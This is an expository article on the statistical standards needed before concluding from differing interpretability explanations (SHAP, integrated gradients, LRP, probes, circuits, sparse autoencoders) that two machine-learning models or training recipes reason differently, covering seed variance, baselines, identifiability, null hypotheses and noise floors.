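# When Different Explanations Show That Two Models Reason Differently: The Statistical Standards

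## What is compared when two models are explained

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, produce their outputs. An interpretability method takes a model and returns an explanation, such as a list of the input words that mattered most for one prediction, or a map of the internal parts that produce a behaviour. Researchers often run one method on two models, get different explanations and conclude that the models reason differently. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what else could have made the explanations differ.

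In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a language model pre-trained on French, 200 times to classify a Belgian broadcaster's articles as news or opinion. The runs used the same data, architecture and training settings and differed only in their random seed. From the 200 models they could pick 100 whose accuracies on the test articles, between 95.0% and 95.7%, were too close for a standard statistical test to distinguish. They explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score backwards through the layers to assign each word a share of it. For one political article, which every model shown correctly labelled as news, the high scores were on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks in the model from seed 1, and on the nouns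 for political actors ("parties", "government", "European Union") in the model from seed 3.

The two models share a recipe and LRP has no random component, so the difference between the maps comes from the randomness of training. The networks may really weigh words differently, with one classifying by style and the other by subject matter, as the maps suggest. In that case, the finding is about two particular runs and is weak evidence about CamemBERT in general. Or the networks may compute much the same thing, and LRP divides relevance differently among overlapping cues. The maps alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

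Explanations also vary between training runs with methods other than LRP and data other than French text. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) changed only the seed or the order of the training data for classifiers of handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and two other attribution methods gave different explanations at similar accuracy. But explanations don't vary this way on every task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned models on ten-word sentences whose label depended only on whether they contained "John" or "James". The LRP explanations were almost identical across seeds, with the relevance concentrated on the name, which was the only thing a model could use to predict the label. News and opinion differ in many overlapping ways, which presumably leaves more room for variation.

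### From training data to explanation

An explanation comes out at the end of a pipeline, and choice and chance both enter at every stage.

| Stage | What the researcher chooses | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, labels, input features | Which examples the sample happens to contain |
| Training | Architecture, learning rate, number of passes over the data | Initial weights, order of examples, dropout |
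| Explanation | Method, baseline, number of steps or samples | Which background rows and feature subsets the method draws |
| Reading | Which inputs to explain, how many top features to report | Which way near-ties fall |

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) makes the same distinction between decisions in building a model and the randomness that remains once those decisions are fixed. In a neural network, the seed controls most of that randomness, and it usually affects several things at once. In the French case, it set the order of the articles, the neurons that dropout switched off at each training step, and the starting weights of the small classification layers on top. The pre-trained body started with the same weights in every run. In a network trained from scratch, all the starting weights are random, so "a different seed" can mean a much bigger change in one study than in another.

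Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied these sources of chance separately. They trained pools of 100 models in which only the initial weights, only the data order or only the dropout varied, plus a pool in which all three varied. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, mean accuracy in the four pools lay between 86.6% and 86.8% at the smallest batch size, too close to identify which source of chance was at work. They compared attributions only where two models predicted the same class, but still warn that low agreement is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

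The explanation method can add randomness of its own. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who is denied a loan by a credit-risk model. One run of SHAP, an attribution method that relies on sampling, ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and application ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. Hwang and colleagues therefore write an explanation of input $x$ as $\phi(x; s_m, s_e)$, where $s_m$ is the model's seed and $s_e$ is the explainer's, and vary the two seeds separately. The separation may not be complete, because their explainer seed controlled the choice of background data but not necessarily all the sampling inside SHAP.

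The comparison also depends on how people read explanations, because they rarely use the raw scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 counted a different set of top features as a disagreement between two explanations, and 18 also counted a different order. If two features score 0.21 and 0.20, a tiny change in the scores can change which one people think "drives" the decision.

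### Five kinds of explanation

Attributions give each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. For a subset $S$ of the $d$ features, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take values from a background dataset. The score of feature $m$ is the average change in $v$ when $m$ joins a subset:

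$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{m\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

With 16 features, as in Alice's data, that means 32,768 subsets per feature, which is why practical versions sample. Integrated gradients instead moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature on the way:

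$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

It has no seed, but it does have a baseline and a number of steps for approximating the integral.

A feature's score depends on the baseline. In a linear model, both methods reduce to the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline (for SHAP, the background average). An income of 40 with weight 0.5 therefore scores +5 against a baseline of 30 and −5 against a baseline of 50, and both scores are correct. Hwang and colleagues note that changing SHAP's background distribution changes the estimand, the quantity the explanation is meant to estimate. The number of steps or samples is a more technical choice, but it can also make a comparison misleading. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*,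 found that models trained on the same data needed different numbers of samples before their explanations stabilized. If the same number is used for both models, a researcher may be comparing a stable explanation of one with an explanation of the other that has not yet stabilized.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. High accuracy means the activations contain that information in a form the probe can read, but not necessarily that the model uses it. Probes can score well even on networks with random weights. A probe also has its own training data and settings, so comparing two models by probing involves four trained systems: the two models and a probe for each.

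A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to produce one behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network in which two different circuits pass this test. The network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node reproduces the behaviour when the other is disabled, so two teams could publish different circuits for the same network.

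Learned features come from a second network trained on the activations of the first. The common type is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. Two models' dictionaries do not list their entries in the same order, so any comparison first needs a rule for matching them. Training the SAE also involves a random seed, separate from the one used to train the model.

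Representation similarity scores compare two models directly, without explaining either one. The researcher feeds both models the same inputs, records their activations and computes one number for how similar the activations are. Individual neurons in separately trained models don't match up one to one, so these scores typically compare something that doesn't depend on how the neurons are numbered, such as which inputs produce similar activations within each model. A low score shows that the representations differ by that measure on those inputs, but it doesn't show whether the models use the difference.

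### The statistics

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for treating all such outputs as statistical estimates inferred from limited data. In an invented example that covers most of the vocabulary, a researcher trains five models with recipe A and five with recipe B, then records the percentage of each model's total attribution that falls on punctuation. The percentages are 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36 for recipe A, and 26, 30, 34, 38 and 42 for recipe B.

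The estimand is the difference between the averages the two recipes would reach over infinitely many training runs. The estimate is the difference between the observed averages, 34 − 28 = 6 points. Variance measures the spread of the runs around their average. It is the sum of squared deviations divided by one less than the number of runs. Here it is 40 for each recipe, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 6.3 points. With only one run per recipe, the researcher might have observed 20 and 42 and reported a gap of 22 points, or observed 36 and 26 and reported a gap in the opposite direction.

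The null hypothesis is the "nothing here" account, in this case that the recipe makes no difference and the labels A and B are arbitrary. If so, any division of the ten numbers into two groups of five was equally likely. There are 252 divisions, and 52 of them give a gap of at least 6 points in one direction or the other. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore 52/252, or 0.21. By convention researchers call a result significant below 0.05. (The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a very common misreading.) When there are too many divisions to list, or when the null is a supply of randomised networks, the researcher draws $N$ cases at random and computes

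$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws at least as extreme as the observed result}}{N + 1}$$

Twenty draws can thus never give a p-value below 1/21, which is just under 0.05.

A confidence interval gives a range for the estimand. The usual 95% method captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies when its assumptions hold, and here it gives −3.2 to 15.2 points. That range includes zero, but a researcher who reads "not significant" as "the same" ignores that it also includes a difference of 15 points. The French study is open to this objection because it calls models "statistically equivalent" when their accuracies did not differ significantly. Bogaert and colleagues themselves note that a larger test set would make smaller gaps significant.

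The effect size is the size of the difference, regardless of the p-value. Here it is 6 points, or about 0.95 standard deviations, which is large by the usual rules of thumb, but five runs are too few to establish it. Twenty runs per recipe with the same averages and spread would narrow the interval to roughly 2 to 10 points. With enough runs, even a half-point gap would be statistically significant, though too small to matter.

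Now suppose the researcher tests 20 word types instead of just punctuation, and the recipes differ on none of them. At a threshold of 0.05, the tests will produce one false alarm on average, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. The simplest remedy for this multiple comparisons problem is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 here. The problem is far worse for attributions over hundreds of words or SAE dictionaries with thousands of entries.

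### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration is a brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion the people were feeling. The software tested each small cube of the image, or voxel, for a change in signal. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, several of them clustered in the brain cavity. Chance would produce about eight. Smoothing the images, a standard step, makes neighbouring voxels change together, so false positives form clusters that look like brain regions. After correction for multiple comparisons, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold. The test compared viewing photographs with rest, not one emotion with another, though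 retellings tend to say that the scan detected emotions in the fish.

In the longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues describe two standards for correction. Controlling the familywise error rate limits the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results, which is less strict and misses fewer real effects. Every major imaging package already offered both, yet only 193 of 260 studies of this type in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used any correction.

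Interpretability researchers cite the dead salmon because their own methods also return findings where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name only for cases where a full analysis produces an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across 300 film-review sentences, some components of its activations still correlate with whether the review is positive, at p < 0.05 without correction.

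Correction would remove those correlations, as it did the salmon's voxels. The paper classes missing corrections as estimation error, along with variation across seeds and datasets. But it also lists three failures that no correction can fix: even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit the model badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well (as with nodes A and B), and the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about.

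A claim about two models needs a different negative control. For the claim that two training recipes lead to different reasoning, the natural control is a pair of models trained with the same recipe, since the recipe can't explain any difference between them. Seeds 1 and 3 of the French classifier are such a pair, and the style-versus-subject interpretation would have fitted them too.

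## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

"Models A and B reason differently" can mean at least three things. A model claim is about two particular trained networks, such as two checkpoints (files of trained weights). A recipe claim is about the training recipes behind them, so it should also hold for other runs of those recipes. A family claim is about two broader groups, such as small and large language models, each covering many recipes. These claims need very different evidence.

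### What to sample for each claim

A model claim treats the two trained networks as fixed. The researcher samples inputs to explain and, if the method has a random component, runs it repeatedly. The French news classifiers from seeds 1 and 3 get different maps for the political article, and further training runs wouldn't change that. Sometimes a model claim is enough, as when a bank is choosing between two finished credit models and doesn't need to know what the same training procedures would produce if run again.

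A recipe claim requires a sample of training runs from each recipe. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. Most published results about BERT come from a few released checkpoints, so they apply to those artifacts and may not hold for the procedure. To study the procedure, Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data order. On most tasks the original checkpoint scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them on one benchmark and did worse than them on another. Small differences in the training set-up may partly explain these exceptions.

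Explaining more inputs can't make up for missing training runs. In the invented example of recipes A and B, the share of attribution on punctuation varied between runs with a variance of 40. If a researcher has one run of each recipe and explains $n$ articles with each, the variance of the gap between the two runs is roughly

$$2\left(40 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one article to the next. More articles shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited articles the gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{80}$, or about 9 points, while the recipes' averages differed by only 6. The researcher also has no way to estimate the 40, because a single run has no spread. This is why one released checkpoint per recipe supports only the model claim, even if a test over ten thousand articles gives a p-value of 0.0001. Borrowing an estimate of the spread from a similar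 recipe is possible, but the conclusion is then only as good as the assumption that the spread carries over.

The one released checkpoint may also be unusual. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine additional seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a suite of open language models, giving ten runs per size. Training was mostly stable, but two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and were outliers in accuracy. Ordinary runs also differed from one another. On individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

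The claims that a set of runs can support also depend on how much training the runs share. The 200 French classifiers all started from one pre-trained CamemBERT, so they sample fine-tuning 200 times but pre-training only once. They can support claims about fine-tuning that checkpoint, but not about CamemBERT's pre-training recipe. The differences among them are probably also smaller than they would be if each model had been trained from scratch. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that models branching off from a common, partly trained model disagree less in their predictions the later they branch.

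When one recipe modifies the other, for example by adding a tuning stage after the same pre-training, Sellam and colleagues recommend pairing the runs. The researcher applies the modification to each checkpoint and compares the model before and after, which accounts for whatever the two versions share. Runs of recipes with different architectures can't be paired this way, so the researcher treats them as independent samples. A researcher can also compare many runs of one recipe with a single fixed model, but the claim is then about a recipe and an artifact, not two recipes.

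For a family claim the researcher has to sample recipes, because seeds say nothing about how much one recipe differs from another in the same family. Suppose that recipes within a family vary around the family average with a variance of 60, and runs of each recipe vary with a variance of 40 as before. With $R$ recipes and $S$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated family average is

$$\frac{60}{R} + \frac{40}{RS}$$

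A hundred runs of one recipe give 60.4. Ten recipes with a single run each give 10, for a tenth of the training runs.

### From one trained model to others

The formula assumes that the researcher can draw recipes at random from the family, which nobody can do in practice. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as interpretability's version of an old problem, inferring something about a population from a sample. Trott defines a model instance as a particular architecture with particular initial parameters, trained on a particular dataset. Research is idiographic if it studies an instance for its own sake and nomothetic if it seeks general laws. Trott argues that interpretability is mostly nomothetic, since one of its high-level goals is to find circuits that recur across models. But researchers rarely say which population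 of models they have in mind, and it isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be.

It is also unclear what counts as "the same" mechanism in two models. Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms might correspond:

- **Functional:** components in both models do the same job.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
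- **Relational:** they connect to other components in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these, position and development, on 1-back attention heads. An attention head is a component that passes information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a 1-back head draws mainly on the token immediately before the current one. Trott measured every head in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, at 16 points in training. The 1-back heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every run. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Curves that all start low and rise will correlate highly anyway, so the shared starting time is better evidence of consistent development. Position was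 less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads usually formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott identified the heads only by where they attend, so the experiment doesn't establish that they have the same function.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern for the heads involved in resolving ambiguous words. The ability to resolve them developed very similarly across Pythia-14M seeds, but the layer containing the key heads varied. Anyone comparing two recipes therefore has to state which property they claim differs. If the claim is that the heads sit in different layers, one run of each recipe provides almost no evidence, because two runs of the same recipe can differ in that way. A difference in when the heads appear would be stronger evidence, because runs of the same recipe hardly differ in timing.

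Trott acknowledges that generalisation is hard to study because developers don't release additional seeds or intermediate checkpoints for most models. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because people build them for particular research or commercial purposes, but argues that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate. Researchers can also start with the existing suites, and many questions about position need several seeds but no intermediate checkpoints.

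The objection has weakened since then. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues worked with three public families of independently seeded models: Pythia up to 410 million parameters, DataDecide up to 1.28 billion, and Marin Delphi from 447 million to 9.7 billion, with three runs at each of eleven sizes. DataDecide includes models of the same sizes trained on two different text collections, which are needed to test a recipe claim about training data. But three runs per recipe is very few (a two-sided test that reshuffles the recipe labels can't give a p-value below 0.10), and most larger models still have only one checkpoint. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that disagreement in predictions between seeds shrinks by only about 27% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters, and disagreement in explanations may not shrink at the same rate. With one checkpoint of each model, it is sensible to make the model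 claim and say so.

### The baseline is part of the estimand

Even a model claim is incomplete until the researcher says what "absent" means for a feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main attribution methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Each requires choosing what replaces an absent feature, which reference to compare with, which path to follow between the reference and the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, or what quantity to pass back through the layers.

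The choice of reference group can by itself create a difference between two explanations. If two banks use the same linear model but each explains its predictions relative to its own customers, the same income can count in an applicant's favour at one bank and against them at the other.

More stable explanations don't solve this. Hwang and colleagues compared SHAP runs that drew background rows at random with runs that summarised the background by clustering. Clustering made repeated runs agree much better. On one credit dataset, though, it produced attributions roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background attributions as random sampling did. This isn't necessarily an error, because clustering the background changes the quantity being estimated.

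A second choice is how the replacement values depend on the features that remain. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two features that are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. Model A outputs $x_1$ and model B outputs $x_2$. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which both models output 1, and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the features. SHAP as defined earlier fills in absent features independently of the others. The conditional version fills them in with values that occur together with the observed ones, so if $x_1$ is 1, the missing $x_2$ must be 1 too. The average outputs are:

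| Features kept | Model A, independent filling | Model B, independent filling | Either model, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, adding $x_1$ raises model A's output by 0.5 whether it is added first or second, and adding $x_2$ never changes the output. The credit splits 100/0 for model A and 0/100 for model B. With conditional filling, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, a 50/50 split for both models. Whether the explanations differ therefore depends entirely on the filling method, since neither calculation has any sampling error.

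*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which worked out the case of model A, argues that independent filling is the right choice. A program's inputs cause its output, however the features relate to each other in the world, so explaining the program means asking what happens when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone. By contrast, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional values, which reflect the information a feature carries even if the model's formula does not include it.

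Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the application, and they test two applications. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted risk fell far more when the rankings came from independent filling, because conditional filling gave credit to features that the model didn't use. They also took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit over correlated genes that a sparse model had left out.

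A claim that two models reason differently is about the models, so independent filling is usually the closer match. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a catch-22. Independent filling evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0), and training does little to control what a network does there. Two training runs could easily produce models that differ only on such inputs. Conditional values require a further model of how the features relate, which may itself be wrong. They can also make identical models appear to reason differently, as when two copies of Model A are each explained with their own local data. The copy explained with data where the features are always equal gets a 50/50 split, and the copy explained with data where they are independent gets 100/0.

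In the example, the careful claim is that A and B respond to different inputs, which would matter if $x_1$ and $x_2$ ever diverged. It would be wrong to add that the two models rely on different information.

### Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

A researcher who only observed models A and B on real inputs could never tell them apart, however many inputs there were. This is a failure of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different distributions of data:

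$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

Unlimited data would settle which value is correct if each value predicted different data. But "outputs $x_1$" and "outputs $x_2$" predict exactly the same data, so more data cannot show which is correct.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea to explanations of all kinds. Its framework defines an interpretability task by a distribution $\mu$ of queries about the network, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and an error measure $D$. A query might ask for the output on some input, or for the output after someone disables a component. The error of an explanation $e$ is its average over the queries:

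$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer for the network on the inputs of interest, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. The task is identifiable if a single explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

Suppose the admissible explanations for model A are "outputs $x_1$" and "outputs $x_2$", and an explanation's error is the fraction of queries for which it predicts the wrong output. If every query uses a real input, both explanations have an error of 0. If a tenth of the queries use (1, 0) instead, "outputs $x_1$" still has an error of 0 but "outputs $x_2$" has an error of 0.1, so changing only the queries has made the task identifiable.

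The same approach works for the small network with two redundant nodes, where a circuit containing either node passes the usual test. A one-node circuit implies that disabling that node will remove the behaviour, but it doesn't. Only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts the result of every query about disabling one or both of them. This is much harder in a large network, because there are far more possible redundancies and each additional type of query requires more data. The paper also distinguishes the average effect of disabling a component, which is identifiable, from the claim that the component is the only location of a mechanism, which is not identifiable if another pathway could do the same work.

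Non-identifiability is especially damaging in comparisons. If two explanations fit one network equally well, a method may return one for model A and the other for model B, even if the networks are copies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state the estimand, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. *Position* (2026), which audits ten papers, likewise asks researchers to disclose the identification assumptions behind causal claims. Researchers can then compare the models' equivalence classes instead of single explanations. On real inputs, models A and B have the same equivalence class, {"outputs $x_1$", "outputs $x_2$"}, so those inputs provide no evidence of a difference. The queries, admissible explanations and error measure also have to be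 the same for both models, because otherwise the researcher is comparing answers to different questions.

### Matching the null hypothesis to the claim

Once the claim is explicit, its null hypothesis mostly follows from it. The main ones are:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | What the researcher randomises |
|---|---|---|
| The method found something real | The result would arise without any learned structure | Weights, or the pairing of inputs with labels |
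| These two trained models differ | Their explanations differ only through randomness in the method | Model labels on repeated runs of the method |
| These two recipes differ | The recipe labels are arbitrary | Recipe labels on whole training runs |
| These two families differ | The family labels are arbitrary | Family labels on whole recipes |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the "nothing here" null to probes. For sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 20 copies with random weights. With only 20 copies, a layer had to beat all of them to pass this test. For parts of speech, the middle layers passed. A third experiment, on the locations of places named in text, randomised Pythia's layers but kept its trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token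 at the input). That changed the null to "the layers add nothing to the embeddings", and the last layers passed. For similarity scores, the usual equivalent is to shuffle how inputs are matched between the two models' activations, and the null is that the two representations are unrelated.

Rejecting "nothing here" doesn't show whether two recipes differ. Two runs of one recipe can each pass easily, because each has learned something, and still get different explanations. Nor do two models necessarily differ because one passes and the other fails. If a probe beats the random networks by 3.0 points in model A (p = 0.04) and by 2.5 points in model B (p = 0.07), the models differ by half a point, and neither p-value is for that difference. A consistent difference between recipes also doesn't show that the explanations reflect anything learned, because probes may score higher on one architecture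 than on another before any training.

The null hypothesis for recipes is that the seed labels are exchangeable, meaning that swapping "A" and "B" between runs would leave the distribution of results unchanged. This is a stricter condition than equal averages. Suppose half of recipe A's runs put all their attribution on punctuation and half put none there, while every run of recipe B puts 50% there. The averages match, but the recipes behave differently. Trott's 1-back heads are a real example, because an average position between layers 3 and 4 describes none of the runs. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap tests averages. It repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples to estimate how uncertain the average difference is. This is appropriate for a claim about averages, so researchers should state whether they are making one.

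Failing to reject the recipe null doesn't show that the recipes are the same. To support that claim, a researcher has to choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen margin. In the punctuation example, with five runs per recipe, that interval extends 7.4 points either side of the estimate, so even an observed gap of zero could not have established that the recipes were within 5 points of each other.

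More runs won't reveal a difference that the explanation method can't detect. A researcher could train a thousand copies each of models A and B, compute conditional Shapley values for all of them, and find a 50/50 split every time. The confidence interval would have zero width, but the two groups would still respond differently to the input (1, 0).

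## How much attributions vary when the recipe stays the same

Attributions from two models nearly always differ somewhat, so a researcher first needs to know the noise floor, which is how much explanations differ when the network or recipe in question stays the same. For a claim about two particular networks, the noise floor is the variation between repeated runs of the explanation method on one network. For a claim about two recipes, it also includes the variation between training runs of one recipe, so it is usually higher.

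### Changing one thing at a time

To measure the floor, the researcher changes only one thing in the pipeline, reruns it, and records how much the explanations differ.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Whether it counts as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Recipe, explainer seed, baseline, inputs | For recipe claims only |
| Explainer seed | Trained model, baseline, inputs | For model and recipe claims |
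| Number of steps or samples | Trained model, baseline, inputs | Only if the number is too low |
| Baseline | Trained model, method, inputs | No, because the estimand changes |
| Method | Trained model, inputs | No, for the same reason |

It's worth keeping the two seeds apart because one kind of noise is much cheaper to reduce. Suppose a feature's attribution varies with variance $\sigma_m^2$ between training runs and $\sigma_e^2$ between explainer runs on one model. If the researcher trains two models with the same recipe and averages $r$ explainer runs on each, the gap between the two attributions has variance

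$$2\left(\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{r}\right)$$

With $\sigma_m^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 9$, the variance of the difference between the two models' attributions is 26 for single explainer runs and 10 for averages of nine. It cannot fall below 8 without more training runs. Explaining both models with the same background rows also helps, because an unusual draw of rows will often shift both explanations in the same direction.

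The inputs have to stay fixed too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which argues that correlated features make rankings unstable, compares 50 models that differed only in seed. They shared the same training data and test set, and the order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. When each seed also had its own split into training and test data, the order was unstable for 37% of pairs. The paper attributes the increase to the change of test set, but the training data changed as well and may account for some of it.

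Choosing the number of samples requires checking convergence. For each dataset, Müller and colleagues trained up to 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights. They raised the number of samples until the next step up no longer halved the variation between repeated explanations. On news articles, none of their 20 models met this criterion at 100 samples with Kernel SHAP, a common sampling version of SHAP, but all of them did at 150. A researcher who used the software's default of 25 would have measured a noise floor that came mostly from using too few samples.

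More computation doesn't make two baselines or two attribution methods agree. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 24 thought the raw values from different methods were not directly comparable. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) later found systematic disagreement among five methods applied to the same models of online students. Adding such disagreements to the noise floor would mix answers to different questions, so it makes more sense to repeat the whole comparison with a second baseline or method and report whether the conclusion changes.

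### Choosing a distance

The size of the noise floor also depends on how the researcher measures distance. Take two runs of an explainer on one loan decision:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Debt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Savings | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loan duration | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Age | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between scores. Only two scores changed, by 0.03 each, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.042$, which is small next to a total attribution of 0.40. Even so, the top feature changed from income to loan duration, so an applicant who read only the first line would get a different reason for the decision.

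Rank correlation ignores the scores and compares positions. Spearman's version, for $d$ features whose positions differ by $\delta_i$, is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $r_s$, is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Income and loan duration each move three places, so $r_s = 1 - 108/120 = 0.1$.

The top-$k$ Jaccard index divides the number of features in both top-$k$ sets by the number in at least one. The top-three sets here share two features, debt and savings, out of four in total, so their index is 2/4 = 0.5. Krishna and colleagues' "feature agreement" divides by $k$ instead, which gives 2/3 ≈ 0.67 for the same pair. Neither measure changes when features switch order within a set.

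Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account and gives the most weight to the top of the list. Let $A_\ell$ be the fraction of features that the two top-$\ell$ lists share. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use,

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

In the example, $A_1$ to $A_5$ are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, and RBO is 0.68.

With more features, rank correlation can mislead in the other direction. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of seeds. The top five features were fairly stable for two types of tree model, with average Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76, but the average for a small neural network was only 0.38, or roughly three shared features out of five. Rank correlation over all 47 features gave a different ordering of the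 models by stability.

The freight study also compared different types of model, after averaging each type's rankings over seeds. The correlations were high, between 0.83 and 0.98, because all the models gave most features little importance. The average top-five Jaccard index was 0.44, slightly higher than between retrained copies of the neural network. This isn't quite a fair comparison, since averaging over seeds removes noise from the rankings of different types, but it shows that a Jaccard index of 0.44 means little without the noise floor.

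For the same reason, a high correlation over a full ranking is only moderate evidence of stability. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports that correlations across seeds averaged 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network on data from elite leagues. Even correlations this high don't rule out changes among the top few features.

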